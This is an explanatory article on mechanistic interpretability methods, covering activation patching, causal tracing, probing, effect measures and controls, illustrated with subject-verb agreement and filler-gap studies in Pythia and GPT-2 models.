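# Explaining language model behaviour by intervening on transformer layers and testing symbolic rules

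## What is being explained, and the two kinds of tool

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. The people who build a model specify only how it learns, so nobody has written down what each number inside it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, and contrasts it with behavioural methods, which treat the model as a black box and compare inputs with outputs. Researchers have two kinds of tool for explaining a model's behaviour from the inside. They can change the numbers inside a layer and observe the effect on the output, or they can state the computation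 as explicit rules.

### A preference for "are"

Given the words "The keys next to the counter", a competent model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". When researchers say that the model prefers "are", they mean only that it assigns this higher probability. The verb must match the subject, "keys", even though the nearest noun is the singular "counter". A model that matched verbs to the nearest noun would prefer "is".

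One correct answer proves little, since a model that always favoured plural verbs would also give it. Researchers therefore use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property under study. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested models from the openly released Pythia family on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences. Early in training the models always preferred the singular verb, which would score 50% if each sentence were counted separately but scored less than 2% on pairs. The fully trained Pythia-1B, with about a billion parameters, got 94.8% of pairs right. On average, the log probability of the right verb was 3.48 higher than that of the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of roughly 32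 to 1 if the logarithm is natural.

The aim is therefore to explain why the model predicts "are" rather than "is" when the subject is "keys" rather than "key". Features that the two sentences share can't explain this difference. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers number agreement in models ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5, with 32 billion.

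Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, follow the philosophy of science in requiring a mechanistic explanation to identify the parts of the system, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. A list of every multiplication that turns the six words into a probability would be complete and true, but it would not explain how the model produces it. Millière and Buckner call this sort of thing re-description. For agreement, Yao and colleagues say that the model needs, at a minimum, parts that register the number of the subject, carry it to the place where the model predicts the verb, and raise the score of the matching form. An explanation has to name the parts that do these jobs and correctly predict what the model will do when somebody intervenes on them.

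### The parts of a transformer

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word of the example is one token, there are six positions, and the prediction of the verb comes from the sixth, "counter". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in Pythia-1B). This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, then leaving out some rescaling steps the layer computes

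h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and passes h″ to the next layer. The Pythia models run the two blocks side by side instead: the MLP block also reads h, and the layer passes on h + Attention(h) + MLP(h). Pythia-1B has 16 layers of this kind. Because each block only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of everything that the blocks have contributed so far. That is why it makes sense to ask what one block contributed.

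An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, eight per layer in Pythia-1B. Each head computes a "query" vector for the current position and a "key" vector for every position up to and including it. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for each position, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the "values", and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. In effect, a head copies information from some positions to others, and the weights determine which positions it copies from.

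An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The entries between the two multiplications are the neurons. Because an MLP block treats each position separately, only attention can carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "counter". Any correct account of the agreement therefore has to include at least one attention head.

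Finally, the model multiplies the last stream vector by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Because that sum is the same for "are" and "is", the difference between their log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. This logit difference is the usual measure of the model's preference between the two words.

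A component is any part of the model whose activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) researchers can replace: the residual stream at a layer, a head, an MLP block, a neuron, or a direction in the space of activations. Researchers study directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild an activation from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. These directions are called SAE features, and researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it. The names warrant caution because Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and still got scores close to those of fully trained ones. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for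 interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

### Information present and information used

Suppose we want to know whether a middle layer holds the subject's grammatical number at the position of "counter". The traditional method is to train a probe, a simple classifier (often a logistic regression), to predict "singular" or "plural" from the activation there. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the number can be decoded from that activation.

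Being able to recover the number at that place does not show that the model uses it there. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, even though the word has no function in the pond. In a transformer, information can be present at a position without being used there because attention copies a great deal from position to position. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of whether models plan their rhymes in advance, raises this possibility about its own probes. The end of a line may encode the rhyme merely because it attended to the rhyming word, with no later computation using that information.

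To check whether a probe had merely memorised its task, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word type a random label and subtracted the probe's accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe can pass this check even if the model does not use the information being probed. Elazar and colleagues (2021) instead removed the property from the activation, by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting the directions it relied on, and then measured the damage to the model's behaviour. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), which describes both experiments, reports their conclusion that probing accuracy does not correlate with how much a property matters to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) reviews work by Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who found high probing accuracy even for properties that a model does not need.

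The clearest demonstration comes from a task where the right answer is known. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions the probe had found did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014. They also trained a model of the same design on simple agreement sentences, and blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

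The remedy is to intervene on the network. Millière and Buckner adopt the interventionist view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some manipulation of X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists can rarely do this in a brain, but researchers routinely do it in a network by running the same sentence through the same weights again with one activation changed. They can delete the activation (ablation) or replace it with the one from the other sentence of the pair (activation patching).

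Interventions also correct conclusions drawn from attention weights. Earlier work had found four heads in GPT-2 that reliably attend from verbs to their subjects, so they seem to be part of the mechanism for agreement. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, forced all four to attend only to the wrong noun, then tested whether the model continued a sentence like "The flower by the bed is" with a word that suits flowers or one that suits beds. On a scale where 1 means that the model behaves as if the subject were the only noun, and 0 as if the wrong noun were, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly followed the subject. Yao and colleagues instead chose heads by the effect of intervening on them. In Pythia-1B, they found one head where replacing its activation with the one from another sentence moved the verb preference 68% of the way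 to that sentence's preference. The results do not conflict, because the studies used different models and measured different outcomes (the meaning of a continuation in GPT-2, the form of the verb in Pythia), but they do suggest choosing heads by their effects rather than by where they attend.

An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model may still be using the information it targets. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studies models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Probes identified the task with 100% accuracy, but patching any single position transferred it 0% of the time. Transfer did occur when the patch covered nearly all the positions, so the model was using the information, but not from any single position. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues could delete certain stream directions with little effect, but when they intervened on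 queries and keys instead, they found that those directions helped compute the attention weights.

### What "neuro-symbolic" means here

The term "neuro-symbolic" usually refers to hybrid systems, in which engineers join a neural network to a logical solver or another symbolic program to improve performance. In work on explanation, it means that researchers take a trained network, leave its weights unchanged, and pair it with a rule system, which is an explicit symbolic account of the computation. For subject-verb agreement, the rule system could consist of just a variable for whether the subject is singular or plural, a rule that sets it from the subject noun, and a rule that picks "are" if the value is plural and "is" otherwise.

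The rule system can be either a hypothesis about the network or a description that an algorithm extracts from it. Researchers write down a hypothesis beforehand, then test it by intervening on both the rules and the network to see whether they respond alike. Causal abstraction formalises this test. Extraction is the older practice. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues recount in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) that researchers extracted rules and decision trees from small networks through the 1990s, but the approach faltered when networks grew so large that the extracted rules were no easier to read than the network.

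Related work designs models to be readable from the start, for instance by training transformers under constraints that let researchers translate the weights back into program code. This may well be a good way to get a model one can understand, but it does not explain how Pythia or GPT-2 chooses a verb.

Patching can show that a component affects a model's output without showing what information the component carries. Suppose that replacing the output of one head turns "are" into "is". The head might carry the number of the subject, the identity of the noun (from which later layers work out the number), or a signal that directly boosts the word "are". Any of these would explain the change. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) faces this difficulty in its cross-language patching experiments, because some of the verb pairs show no visible difference in form. It concludes that the heads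 support predicting the right form in context, but not that they always encode the grammatical contrast. Stating a symbolic rule helps because the rule has further consequences to test. If the head carries number, the same replacement should also turn "have" into "has", which would not happen if the head only boosted "are".

A rule that fits inputs and outputs has the opposite weakness. "Agree with the subject" predicts every answer in a set of sentences like "The keys next to the counter", but so does "agree with the first noun". We can separate the two rules by adding sentences where they disagree, such as "Next to the cabinets the key", but this can't show that the network works the way the surviving rule describes. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) criticise most rule extraction for this reason in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical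 Ablation*, and give arithmetic as an example. "Add the two numbers" may fit a model's correct answers well, but earlier researchers who looked inside found no general procedure for addition, only neurons that fire for patterns such as an operand ending in 0, each of which shifts the answer slightly.

Researchers explain how a model chooses the verb after "The keys next to the counter" in roughly the following way. They write minimal pairs and confirm that the model gets both members right. They copy activations from the "key" run into the "keys" run, layer by layer, and note where the model stops preferring "are". They narrow those layers down to particular heads and MLP blocks, then use removals and new sentences to check that these components are responsible for the verb choice. Next, they write a rule system with a variable for number, set that variable to singular, make the matching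 change inside the network, and see whether both now give "is". If they do, researchers still need to ask whether the comparison is so flexible that it could have succeeded even if the model doesn't follow the rule. If nobody has a rule to propose, researchers can try to extract one from the model and test it the same way.

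## How to run a patching experiment

Patching needs three runs of the same model. A run on the source input supplies the activations, and a run on the base input shows what the model does without intervention. Researchers then repeat the base run, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the source run. If this shifts the model's preference from "are" to "is", that activation carries information that distinguishes "key" from "keys", and the later layers use it. The runs are easy to program, but choosing the sentences, the replacement and the measure is hard because each choice affects which components look important.

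### The steps

The steps below follow *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), with an added check that the model gets the pairs right and an added average over pairs.

1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key next to the counter" and "The keys next to the counter".
2. Run the model on both members of each pair, and confirm that it prefers "is" after one and "are" after the other.
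3. Run it on the source sentence and save ("cache") the activations.
4. Run it on the base sentence, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the scores of "is" and "are".
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer and position.
7. Average the results over many pairs.

The choice of prompt pair determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" lets patching find components that process the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian translation lets patching find components that register the language, but it may miss the ones that recall the city, because both prompts need them. Similarly, patching between the "key" and "keys" sentences will not reveal the components that predict some verb after "counter",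 since both sentences need a verb there.

Everything except the property under study should therefore stay fixed. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) uses templates to generate pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The distracting noun, "senators", is plural in both, so a patch cannot work by changing it. The tokens also have to line up, because copying the fourth position of one run into the same position of another makes little sense if the words there play different roles. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied Python snippets whose comments or names contradict the code. They wrote 45 sets of three snippets and made sure that all four models split each changed passage into the same number of tokens.

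The second step matters because models fail such pairs quite often, and if a model does not distinguish the two sentences, there is no difference to trace. On the 29 grammatical tasks in *CausalGym*, where guessing would score 50%, the average accuracy of the Pythia models ranged from 62% with 14 million parameters to 89% with 6.9 billion. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that proposes equations to fit data. They kept only the inputs that the model handled correctly, so that any failure had to come from the patch. With this filter, the results describe only those inputs.

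For the residual stream of Pythia-1B, the sweep takes 96 patched runs per pair (16 layers times 6 positions), or about 10,000 short runs for 100 pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting at this coarse level and then moving to finer components. Some results are predictable, so they can be used to catch bugs. Patching the position of "The" must change nothing, because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, and the sentences are identical up to that point. Overwriting the token vector of "keys" before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word to "key" in the prompt, so it must reproduce the source's output exactly. Overwriting the final position after the last layer must also reproduce that output exactly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a final-layer check of this kind and reports a recovery of exactly 1.000, with no variation.

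### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The base is "The keys next to the counter", the source is "The key next to the counter", and the logit difference is the score of "is" minus the score of "are". The base run gives −2.5, so the model prefers "are". The source run gives +3.0. We copy the residual stream at the final position, after one of the middle layers, from the source run into the base run, and the logit difference becomes +0.8. The patch has moved the model 3.3 units along a gap of 5.5:

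recovered share = (patched − base) / (source − base) = (0.8 + 2.5) / (3.0 + 2.5) = 0.60

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect on this preference, and a share of 1 means it made the preference for "is" as strong as it is after "key". A negative share means the patch pushed the model further towards "are". A share above 1 means the preference for "is" became stronger than it is after "key".

If patching one component recovers a share of 0.60, a patch one layer later might recover 0.70, largely because it carries the same information. The shares from a sweep therefore need not add up to 1, and a share of 0.60 does not mean that the component holds 60% of the information about number.

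Dividing by the gap exaggerates the effect of a patch when the gap is small. If the two unpatched runs differed by 0.1, a stray shift of 0.5 would count as a recovery of 500%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small gaps, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) instead reports the raw logit difference for a control whose two unpatched runs were nearly identical. Either method is fine, as long as researchers state how many pairs they dropped and why.

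### What to put in place of the activation

The example used an activation from another sentence. Researchers also use zeros, averages and random noise, which differ in how far they push the model from the states that ordinary text produces.

Zero is usually not a neutral value for a component's output. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect the output to be zero when the component has nothing to contribute. Suppose a head adds roughly the same large vector on every sentence, plus a small part that depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. The later layers learned their weights with the large vector present. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, and the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the subject's number. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for patching models that score other models' answers,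 singles out zeros as especially likely to produce abnormal activations.

Replacing the output with its mean over many inputs keeps the constant part and removes what varies. This is gentler, but the result depends on which inputs go into the average. A mean over "key" and "keys" sentences mostly blurs grammatical number, whereas a mean over general web text also removes the information that the sentence is about a key. The mean may also be a vector that no sentence produces. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zeros for its main experiments and sensibly repeats them with means to check whether the findings depend on the choice.

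An activation from the other member of a minimal pair is one the model actually produces in nearly the same context. Patching it in also removes less information, because it changes only the subject's number. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it for both reasons. The patch still combines a "key" activation at one position with "keys" activations everywhere else, which the model never normally does, but it tends to depart less from the model's normal activations than zeros or means do.

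Researchers who use noise generally add it to the input and then restore a component. The best-known procedure of this kind is causal tracing.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues first ran the prompt normally and saved every activation. They then ran it again with random Gaussian noise added to the token vectors of the subject, so that the model lost track of what the sentence was about. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring the saved activation at one layer and position, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. They defined two quantities:

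total effect = P(normal run) − P(noisy run)

indirect effect = P(noisy run with one activation restored) − P(noisy run)

They averaged these over 1,000 prompts that the model completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. On average it reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, so restoring an activation could recover about 18.5 percentage points. Meng and colleagues argued from the resulting maps that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

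With noise, the experimenter doesn't have to write a second sentence but does have to decide how much noise to add. When Meng and colleagues used noise with one standard deviation instead of three, it did too little damage for them to see clearly what a restored activation contributed.

Restoring a single MLP block generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP blocks of ten consecutive layers at a time and plotted the result at the middle layer of the window. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the effect of restoring such windows with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. A peak at layer 17 in such a plot therefore reflects the combined effect of several layers and is little evidence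 about layer 17 alone.

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether noise and word replacement give the same results. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. When they replaced the subject instead, the peak nearly vanished. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, word replacement gave the sharper peaks.

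Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On normal sentences, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", and the heads attend to "John" in the same way. If researchers add noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the copying heads, which recovered the whole preference for "Mary" after a word swap (a share of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it after noise. Noise therefore hides the name but also disrupts the mechanism that researchers are trying to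 map, so Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement wherever the tokens line up.

Their experiments covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* more recently compared Gaussian noise with neutral replacement words. The two methods agreed in the late layers but diverged in the early ones, where noise had disturbed the inputs to the relevant heads. The paper's main claims held with both methods. The divergence in early layers fits the earlier result, since the noise enters at the bottom of the model. Findings based on noise deserve the most suspicion when they concern the first few layers.

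### How to measure the change

The same patch can look stronger or weaker depending on the measure. The table below extends the invented example to four patches and gives the probability of "is" as if "is" and "are" were the only words available.

| Logit difference after the patch | Recovered share of the logit difference | Recovered share of the probability of "is" | Model now prefers "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
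| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 | no |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | no |
| +0.8 | 0.60 | 0.70 | yes |
| +2.0 | 0.82 | 0.92 | yes |

Accuracy (the last column) counts the patch that reaches −0.5 as a complete failure and the one that reaches +0.8 as a complete success. This makes it a poor guide in a sweep, because many components usually contribute a little each. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy acceptable for confirming a finished hypothesis but recommend a continuous measure for exploring.

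Probability is continuous, but it exaggerates changes near the point where the model switches words and shrinks them elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference avoids this problem because each block adds its output to the residual stream and so, ignoring some rescaling, adds a fixed amount to the logit difference. A component that raises the logits of "is" and "are" equally doesn't change the difference, which is what we want when studying how the model chooses between them.

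Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that lower the score of the right name in the "John and Mary" sentences. After Zhang and Nanda swapped a name, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. No patch could lower it by more than 0.03, so the effect of one of the two heads fell below their detection threshold. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they could no longer detect either head this way, although they could still detect both using the logit difference.

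The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so badly that it has no preference between "is" and "are", the logit difference in the worked example rises from −2.5 to 0. The recovered share is then 2.5/5.5, or 0.45, which looks like a substantial finding about grammatical number. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each word's logit separately. A patch that carries the singular should raise the logit for "is" as well as lower the one for "are".

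Work on grammar often uses a log-odds score instead. Let b be the base and s the source, let w be the word that fits b and v the word that fits s, and write p′(v | b←s) for the probability of v when the model runs on b with an activation from s. For each pair, Arora and colleagues compute

log [ p(w | b) / p(v | b) × p′(v | b←s) / p′(w | b←s) ]

In the worked example, w is "are" and v is "is", and the score is 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3. This score is the numerator of the recovered share, so it measures the same shift without dividing by the gap. That avoids the problem with small gaps but makes scores harder to compare between models or constructions whose gaps differ.

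Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, changed the formula because they wanted to study words like "any", which need a setting such as negation. "No student has liked any" is a good start to a sentence, and "The student has liked any" is not. The obvious alternative, "some", makes a bad yardstick, because whether "any" is allowed has little to do with how likely "some" is. They therefore follow the single word w across both sentences, and average this quantity over pairs:

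log [ p(w | b) / p(w | s) × p′(w | s←b) / p′(w | b←s) ]

Here b is the sentence with "No" and w is "any". The score is how far the log probability of "any" falls when the "No" sentence receives an activation from the "The" sentence, plus how far it rises when the "The" sentence receives one from the "No" sentence. Kumon and Yanaka show that the total equals that of the original score for constructions where they use every pair in both orders. For other constructions, the new score doesn't compare "any" with a second word, so a component that raises both "any" and "some" can still score well. The new score also combines two effects that may differ greatly, so a fall of 4 with no rise gets the same score as a fall of 2 with a rise of 2.

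Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, but in a more recent comparison, van Breda and Acar got the most reliable results by patching with mean activations and measuring accuracy. They were looking for small sets of components that could produce a given operator, such as sine, while they patched everything else. Patching with activations from other equations sometimes failed to remove the behaviour. When they patched every component this way, "sin" was still among the model's top three guesses 24% of the time, whereas with means it never was. However, their model generates equations rather than text, and they were testing whole sets of components, a task for which Heimersheim and Nanda also accept accuracy. The logit difference remains the better default for a sweep over a language model, but computing the other measures from the same runs takes almost no extra computation.

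### Restoring and corrupting

Causal tracing restores a component in a damaged run. Researchers can also put a damaged activation into a normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

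To see why the results can differ, suppose that component C raises the score of "is" on the basis of two earlier components, A and B. In one version C needs both of them to register a singular subject (A AND B). In the other, either is enough (A OR B). This is what happens when we patch one component at a time:

| Component patched | AND, restoring | AND, corrupting | OR, restoring | OR, corrupting |
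|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | "is" lost | "is" restored | no effect |
| B | no effect | "is" lost | "is" restored | no effect |
| C | "is" restored | "is" lost | "is" restored | "is" lost |

With AND, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, so only corrupting reveals all three components. With OR, only restoring reveals all three, because B is enough to produce the output when A is corrupted. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head behaves like AND, and heads that back each other up behave like OR. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect when researchers removed the original component, so the original appeared to matter less than a third as much as it did.

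*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model with a single block. In some cases with two or more components, patching any one of them flips the model's decision, but removing any one does not. A researcher who only patched components would conclude that every one is decisive, and a researcher who only removed them would conclude that none matters.

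A null result therefore doesn't rule out a component's involvement. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information lies elsewhere, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes a restoration score of zero to mean that a component does not contribute. Both interpretations are wrong in the AND case, where restoring A alone has no effect even though the mechanism needs it.

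A component that restores the answer when patched may still depend on earlier components. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because its saved activation already reflects what the head did. The neuron is therefore sufficient only given all the earlier computation that produced its activation.

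Neither sentence in an agreement pair is damaged, so the labels depend on which behaviour we want to explain. Copying a component's value from the "key" run into the "keys" run tests whether the component is sufficient for "is", and also whether its plural value is necessary for "are". Abdelsalam and colleagues patch in both directions. Doing this for every pair tests sufficiency and necessity for each verb. Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration, so their advice about noise and measures may not fully apply to corruption.

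### Controls

Any patch disturbs the model to some extent, so researchers should also patch between sentences that differ in something irrelevant. For "The keys next to the counter", we could take the replacement from "The lamps next to the counter". The correct verb is "are" in both cases, so if the logit difference changes, the component may carry the identity of the noun instead of its number. A replacement from "The keys next to the counters" would show whether the component carries the number of the nearest noun. The gap between the unpatched runs is almost zero for these pairs, so the results should be reported in raw units rather than as a fraction of that gap.

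Kumon and Yanaka included a different kind of control, using pairs such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The model has to carry information over a similar distance, but the task is to recall a country. A component that scores equally well on both tasks is probably not specific to grammar. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* also substitutes a random vector of the same length as the real replacement, to test whether any vector of that length would have had the same effect.

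Second, researchers should test the result on new vocabulary. Plain patching trains nothing, but picking the best result from a sweep can still overfit the data. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, which makes 768 combinations of head and position in a six-token sentence, and the highest of 768 noisy scores will tend to be too high. Researchers should choose the component on one set of pairs and report its score on another. Kumon and Yanaka built a test set from words and templates that did not appear in their other sentences. New words also expose a component that responds to "keys" rather than to plurals in general.

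Finally, a report should give the spread over pairs as well as the mean. An average recovered share of 0.60 over 100 pairs could mean that every pair recovers about 0.60, or that 60 pairs switch completely and 40 do not move at all, which would suggest that the model handles the two groups differently. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found a similar problem when it revisited causal tracing. Many individual facts did not show the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described, and the averages were less stable than theirs.

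*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals from resampling its prompts 1,000 times. This is good practice, but the intervals describe how precisely we know the mean and don't show how much individual pairs vary. With 60 complete switches and 40 failures, the interval would run from about 0.50 to 0.70, which looks reasonable even though no pair is near 0.60. A histogram of the 100 shares would show the split.

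## Reading a map of layers: filler-gap sentences, polarity items and agreement

A sweep over layers and positions gives one number for each layer and position, which researchers usually plot as a coloured grid. The table below shows part of such a grid for the invented example. Each cell shows the share of the logit difference recovered when we copy the residual stream at that layer and position from "The key next to the counter" into "The keys next to the counter".

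| Where we patch | "The" | "keys" | "next" | "counter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| After layer 7 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| After layer 10 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| After layer 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As with the bug checks described earlier, the column for "The" and the first and last rows are fixed in advance. The informative part is the shift of high scores from "keys" to "counter" between layers 3 and 10. Attention heads in those layers must have moved the information.

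Maps of real models show the same handover. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched models such as OLMo-2-13B using pairs of prompts like "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". Patching had its effect at the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late ones. Some handover has to happen, so what we learn from such a map is how deep in the model it happens and what route it takes.

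Cells can also be negative. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) mapped GPT-2 Small on "John and Mary" sentences, over 12 layers and 15 positions. Patching the position of the repeated name gave large negative shares in the early layers, which faded by the middle of the network. The final position became dominant only in layers 10 and 11.

Patching the residual stream at a position replaces everything the position has received up to that layer, whereas patching one attention or MLP block replaces only what that block adds. It therefore helps to read the two kinds of map together. A jump in the stream's score at "counter" shows that information arrived there, and the block maps show which block added it.

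### Fillers, gaps and words like "any"

Kumon and Yanaka made all of these maps, plus one for single heads, to find out whether a model handles different constructions with the same components. They chose two grammatical phenomena that each appear in many constructions.

In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" is the object of "liked", although it comes well before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Because "who" fills the gap, the sentence can end there, and adding "her" would make it ungrammatical. If we replace "who" with "that", the verb still needs an object, so the sentence can continue with "her" but can't end at "liked". The model therefore has to retain information about the filler until it reaches the verb.

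The second phenomenon concerns negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that need a particular setting. The word that creates this setting, such as "no" or "if", is called the licensor. The table shows some of Kumon and Yanaka's pairs.

| Construction | With filler or licensor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | The man knows who the teacher liked **.** | The man knows that the teacher liked **her** |
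| Cleft | It was the man that the boss scared **.** | It was clear that the boss scared **him** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the dancer is listening to **is** | That the dancer is listening to **you** |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the kid the guest hated **.** | Actually, the guest hated **them** |
| Conditional | The host will sleep if the guest eats **any** | The host will sleep while the guest eats **some** |
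| Superlative | This is the fastest kid that had liked **any** | This is the fast kid that had liked **some** |

Kumon and Yanaka studied seven filler-gap constructions and eight polarity constructions, along with the capital-city control described earlier. The fillers vary ("who", "the man", "the kid"), so a component that merely responds to the word "who" is less likely to score well on every construction. In the filler-gap constructions, the words after the verb vary too. For the polarity constructions, they could use only "any" and "ever", because no other items fit all eight. They tested three Pythia models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 12 billion. Each filler-gap construction had 200 test examples, half of them from a separate vocabulary and template.

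### The route from filler to verb

In Pythia-1B, the maps for the seven filler-gap constructions look much alike but differ from the capital-city map. The early layers, including their MLP blocks, process the filler at its own position. At the verb, where the model makes its prediction, the score of the residual stream rises sharply around layer 7. Only a few heads have high scores there, mainly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9, counting from zero). MLP blocks at the verb matter in the layers after that.

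Kumon and Yanaka describe this as a flow in which early MLP blocks encode the filler's syntactic role, the middle-layer heads carry it to the verb, and later MLP blocks turn it into the output.

The map supports the middle step best. Replacing the output of head 7.5 at the verb shifts the choice between "." and "her", and only attention can bring information to the verb from an earlier word. The other two steps involve more interpretation, because a high score shows that the information passes through a layer but not what operation the layer performs. An early MLP block could score highly at the filler because it encodes a syntactic role, detects a particular kind of word, or produces a signal that later makes pronouns less likely. The late MLP blocks could be determining that the sentence may end, or just strengthening a decision that the heads have already delivered.

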